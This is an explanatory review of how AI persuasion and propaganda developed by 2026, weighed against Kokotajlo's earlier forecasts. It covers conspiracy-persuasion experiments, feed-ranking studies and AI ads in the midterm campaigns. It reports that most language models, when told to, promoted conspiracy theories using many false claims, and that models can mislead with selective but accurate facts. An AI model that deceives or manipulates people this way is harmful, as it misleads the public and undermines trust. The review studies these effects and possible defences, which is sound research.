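People do not seem to have changed their minds merely because they were talking to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025). Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues concluded that their chatbots succeeded despite being perceived as AI (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026).

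This shows that AI can help the truth, but the truth-wins argument holds only if AI helps falsehood less. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

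| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When allowed to lie, most of the models were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at rebutting them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the total number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. So Kokotajlo's doubt looks justified, at least for a single conversation with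 someone who hasn't made up their mind.

Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also worked. After a second conversation, in which people learned that the AI had misled them and heard its false claims rebutted, their belief dropped below where it had started. This was the closest the experiments came to letting both sides argue, but it favored the correction, because real campaigns don't tell people that their propaganda was misleading.

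The advantage most relevant to the ecosystem analogy was in sharing, because a meme spreads poorly if people believe it but keep it to themselves. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. It rose by less than nine points after Claude or Grok promoted the theory, which could be chance, and Gemini had no clear effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, this protection is weakest inside a closed group that already accepts the falsehood, and Barnes feared that persuasive AI would create such groups.

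### Who would hold the best tools

Kokotajlo expected the largest ideologies to have the best tools. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which companies, campaigns and states with the most resources deploy the most capable AI and replace the professional persuaders they now employ. They add that power could concentrate even if every campaign had equal access, because the companies that build the models could decide which positions those models will argue for, and so give those positions an advantage in every contest in which people use the models.

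The conspiracy experiments contain a small example of a supplier's influence. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 complied only 21.4% of the time and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in it fell by 14 points. Competing models almost always complied. The supplier's influence favoured the truth here, but a company could use the same power to favour its own politics, and its customers might all end up with the same slant. This route to fewer ideologies differs from Kokotajlo's because the winning ideology would not need many adherents at the start.

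Cheap access could have the opposite effect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Barnes thought the populist right in the United States had fewer writers and academics than the left, and that AI could make up the shortage. In her central scenario for ten years ahead, people with money or technical skill tune AI personas to found strange cults, and 1% of the population donates to one or regularly chats with its AI.

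By 2026, access to persuasive AI looked more equal than Kokotajlo had assumed, since anyone could rent the models in these experiments. That weakens his prediction of fewer ideologies, but not Clarke's prediction of stickier ones. Access could become less equal if the leading companies kept their most persuasive systems for themselves or favoured customers.

### Defences

Kokotajlo wrote several times that defences would improve, and a reader asked which ones he meant. The reader could think of only two for the long run. People could solve the philosophical problem of what makes an argument correct, then have their AIs filter out arguments that are merely persuasive. Or they could communicate only with a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run but thought there were nearer problems to get past first. He hoped that debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides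 and expose each other's errors to a judge, might help, but he wasn't confident. He also mentioned the internet's searchable record of past conversations.

Filtering out false statements is the easiest of these to try, and the accuracy instruction in the table is a simple version of it. The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and didn't clearly weaken the case against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model stopped arguing for the theory once it had to stick to facts. But an accurate model can still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A filter that checks one claim at a time would let most of those conversations through.

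To catch them, an AI would have to judge whether the conclusion follows, which developers find much harder to train. Barnes explained that any listener can report whether an argument was persuasive, but it may take an expert to say whether it was correct. A commenter on her report thought the gap was widest in philosophy, where nobody has a good account of what it means to be correct. Moral and political arguments often depend on philosophical questions, so the filter would be least reliable on the subjects that divide ideologies.

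People who distrust the large AI companies may prefer an AI filter supplied by their own church, party or government. That filter could protect them from manipulation by outsiders, but it could also help the group keep its members by blocking arguments that might have changed their minds.

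## What AI had done to public debate by 2026

Kokotajlo's 2020 post gave no dates, so nobody could score its predictions, but in August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year as the most plausible continuation of the one before, and he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

In the story, developers in 2024 train large models to persuade. Some learn from opinion polls which content moves people towards a given opinion on average. Political campaigns use the models heavily before the presidential election. By 2026 most forums, news sites and even email programs practise some propaganda and censorship. The internet has four territories, which belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Good models are expensive, so small companies rent Google's and accept the slant that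 comes with them. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" set of services with its own social network and payment system, but it is buggy and years behind.

Kokotajlo's comment on Barnes's report also set a deadline of 2026 for propaganda to double and censorship to become a hundred times cheaper. As a baseline, he supposed that in 2020 each hour of partisan content a person consumed per week moved them two percentile points along the ideological spectrum.

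A reader who reviewed the 2020 post about a year later drew four more predictions from it. Kokotajlo found them reasonable but much too early, and said he was thinking of about five years, or late 2026. He wasn't sure that any single government would ever spend $1 billion on automated propaganda, or that chatbots would ever matter much. He thought the best persuasion tools might always be something other than chatbots.

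| Forecast | Origin | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 million people in the US and EU use chatbots regularly | Reviewer | Happened |
| A government turns out to have spent over $1 billion on automating propaganda | Reviewer | No known case |
| Online ideological conflict spills into the real world more often | Reviewer | Too vague to score |
| The internet breaks into walled gardens, including separate ones for the American left and right | Reviewer and 2021 story | Partly happened |
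| Campaigns use models trained on shifts in opinion | 2021 story | Works in experiments, no confirmed use |
| A religious coalition runs its own internet services | 2021 story | Did not happen |
| Rules on AI propaganda are patchy and poorly enforced | 2021 story | Patchy in the US, enforcement unclear |
| Censorship costs a hundredth as much | Comment on Barnes | No measurement |
| Propaganda has twice the effect per hour | Comment on Barnes | No measurement |

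### Kokotajlo's own verdict

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Kokotajlo wrote that he was a bit less concerned about AI propaganda. He didn't know why and thought he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He later judged that he had been mostly wrong about censorship, because companies and governments were adding new AI to their censorship and recommendation systems more slowly than he had forecast. He also learned that Russian disinformation had mattered less in the 2016 American election than he had thought.

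The story's predictions did well overall. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades those for 2022 to 2024, and its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong, out of 35. (The printed totals for the last two groups, 8 and 6, are arithmetic errors.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, the year the propaganda appears in the story. The grader, who spent about an hour on the scoring, thought the technical claims had held up better than those about society. The good overall score is therefore weak support for the forecasts about propaganda.

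In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo discussed his predictions with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* and said that he had "basically missed this". AI propaganda did happen, but less than he had feared. He also counted the divided internet as a failed prediction, because plenty of left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. In 2025 he had half-joked that Musk's purchase and Donald Trump's Truth Social might mean that things were on track.

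Kokotajlo offered two explanations. His usual one was that governments, companies and parties had been slower to use the technology for bad ends than he had feared, but during the interview he began to doubt it and said he was confused. His other explanation was political. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate content accordingly, so he expected them to automate that moderation and conservatives to leave for their own platforms. Then this kind of moderation fell out of favor. Some companies began to support Trump and others became more neutral, so conservatives had less reason to leave.

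The political explanation is more convincing. The weakness in Kokotajlo's forecast is that he reasoned mainly from what language models would make possible, while whether platforms split depended on who owned them and which party those owners wanted to please. AI did not prompt the creation of Truth Social or of Bluesky, a rival to X.

Kokotajlo also said his verdict had "huge error bars". The effect of AI propaganda might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or it might be negligible. The people who run bot farms may know, but they don't publish their findings. He argued that looking for partisan chatbots was the wrong test, because a company that wanted to win votes for Republicans would tilt its model only very slightly. No single answer would look odd, and the influence would lie in the model's behaviour over many conversations, so researchers would have to measure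 the effect on users.

That would take a large experiment. Suppose a tilt moves users by half a point on a 100-point scale on which opinions have a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 / 0.5)² ≈ 56,000 people in each group.

Asking people for their opinions beforehand would reduce the number. A large AI company could still run such a test far more easily than a university.

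Kokotajlo did not believe any company was doing this. No whistleblower had come forward, and companies seemed to be hedging between the political factions. He and Collier also thought a developer would struggle to measure influence well enough to train on it. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion experiments suggests that this would be less difficult than they thought, at least for short conversations with paid volunteers. The lack of whistleblowers is better evidence that no company was doing this, though it is weaker if only a few employees would need to know.

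### What feed experiments found

Researchers have tested the effects of recommendation algorithms by changing what people see. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made participants' attitudes less polarised.

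Later experiments did find effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. People's dislike of their political opponents increased when the extension moved up posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party, and decreased when it moved those posts down. The paper also includes a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased both polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

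*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five ranking algorithms in a large field experiment, using several rounds of surveys and data on what participants did on the platforms. Four of the algorithms aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers found statistically significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had named in advance: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Political knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

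These findings may be compatible if the hostility of a post matters more than which side it comes from. This is only a guess, because the platforms, periods and methods differed. But the experiments show that a feed can work as a persuasion tool in Kokotajlo's sense, in either direction. His story includes a mild version, a feed that nudges its users towards less hate speech.

Researchers changed the feeds in these experiments, so the results don't show whether any platform uses its feed to push an ideology. They also don't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. People's friends would then see different posts and might write different ones, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

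### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

The best-documented political use of AI by late 2026 was in American campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, looked for AI-made ones by following news reports, checking for AI disclaimers and watching for synthetic images and deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). It had found 33 ads by May and at least 164 by 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million. By October it had found 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The final spending figure, from the journalism institute Poynter, was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent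 $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

These totals are probably too low, because nobody can spot every use of AI. The money went on promoting the ads, at about $620,000 per ad in the October figures. Without AI, campaigns would probably have spent much of it on conventional ads. The rise from 2024 therefore shows that campaigns became willing to show voters AI-made material, not that voters saw thousands of times more propaganda.

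Some of the ads were openly fake. Deseret News (2026) described a 40-second clip from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, that showed his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Utah requires ads to disclose AI, but there is no federal rule, so Kokotajlo's forecast of patchy rules was right for the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, though this is illegal only where a law requires disclosure.

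Javaid (2026) reported on the midterms under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans, who had used the ads most, suffered heavy losses, and their strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. These results rule out a very large effect, but not one of a percentage point or so. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads. To find out, a campaign would have to withhold its AI ads from randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere.

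FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that campaigns make AI campaign videos for online influencers who already like the candidate and can bring in followers and donations. If so, winning over undecided voters may not have been the main purpose. That would fit the first use of persuasion tools in Kokotajlo's argument, in which believers aim them at each other, and the petition experiments, in which the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

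Several researchers had expected little direct persuasion from AI. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce what people already see and do, because most people will keep consuming little political news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already see so many messages during an election that one more makes little difference, and that a flood of AI content may even increase demand for authentic material. Both arguments are stronger for ads, which people see in passing, than for long conversations.

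Campaigns had also begun to try AI conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. This is the use closest to the laboratory experiments, and it could grow quickly because American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle. But nobody seems to have published data on how much these exchanges persuaded voters or how many voters replied.

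AI could also harm public reasoning without changing anyone's vote. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, worries less about voters believing fakes than about politicians dismissing real recordings as fake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor adds that a fake can leave an emotional impression even on people who know it is fake. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the harm.

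### Covert operations

There is much less evidence about covert propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told reporters that anyone could now run an operation very cheaply, at a quality that was impossible in 2016. She added that an operator can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past the moderators.

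The most likely change is that propaganda became cheaper to produce. Barnes's 2021 report cites an estimate that workers paid by the Chinese Communist Party wrote about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total. It also cites a study of 2016 data that found the Chinese state was not using automation for propaganda. A language model could now write such posts for a fraction of the wages, and readers might not notice the difference. This would save the state money, but it would change public opinion only if the posts became more numerous or more convincing.

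Bots can mislead people about how popular an opinion is without persuading them to hold it. Kokotajlo told Collier that when he wants to know what people think about a subject, he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter and assumes that the commenters are typical, though he knows this is a bad method. A few thousand automated accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular to someone like him, and a politician or journalist with the same habit might act on the mistake.

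### Chatbots: wide reach, similar politics

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly in 2026. He told Collier that the real number was already in the billions, which would mean he had underestimated it. Hackenburg and colleagues give a more cautious figure of hundreds of millions each week, which would make the story about right.

Politics is a small part of this use. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an analysis of queries to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and of conversations that ChatGPT users donated to researchers. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts far more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. A Pew survey found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People also encounter AI without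 seeking it out. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

An audit found that most chatbots were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time when asked when, where and how to vote, with worse results in Spanish. The errors could cause some people to lose their vote, but this is a different problem from ideological persuasion.

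Campaigners nevertheless care what chatbots tell voters. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. This resembles a weak form of the "Imperius Curse" on Kokotajlo's list, because campaigners try to influence the AI, which then informs voters.

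Companies could change their chatbots' politics more directly, but Collier thought this had proved difficult. She had the impression that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, gave similar answers on many controversial questions. A Chinese developer had told her that the official line was a crude layer over a model that reflected the same training data as the others. She thought xAI had had only limited success in moving Grok away from conventional liberal opinions. Kokotajlo found this plausible but thought nobody really knew. He said the attempt at influence backfired horribly when Grok began to talk about "white genocide". That fits the experiment in which ChatGPT became less persuasive once people perceived it as biased.

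These are impressions from an interview, and a systematic comparison might find larger differences. If Collier is right, chatbots have worked against the kind of online division in Kokotajlo's story. People on the left and right can use different social networks and still get much the same answers from their chatbots. That might leave people with more facts in common, but any mistake in the shared training data would reach nearly everyone.

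### The missing measurements

In 2021 Kokotajlo asked for data on the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. No such data seems to exist for censorship, so nobody can say whether its cost has fallen by a factor of two or a hundred.

The evidence on propaganda is fragmentary. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise earlier research in which the first AI persuaders did no better than human communicators on average and could not match professional debaters. Later systems matched or outperformed ordinary people, and by 2026 AI was beating elite debaters. That is clear progress, but the experiments used different issues and audiences, and they measured the effect of single conversations. Kokotajlo's forecast was about the effect of an hour of media every week, and his starting figure of two percentile points was a supposition. To test whether that effect has doubled, researchers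 would need to repeat one experiment every year with the same issues and kind of audience, using the best tools then available.
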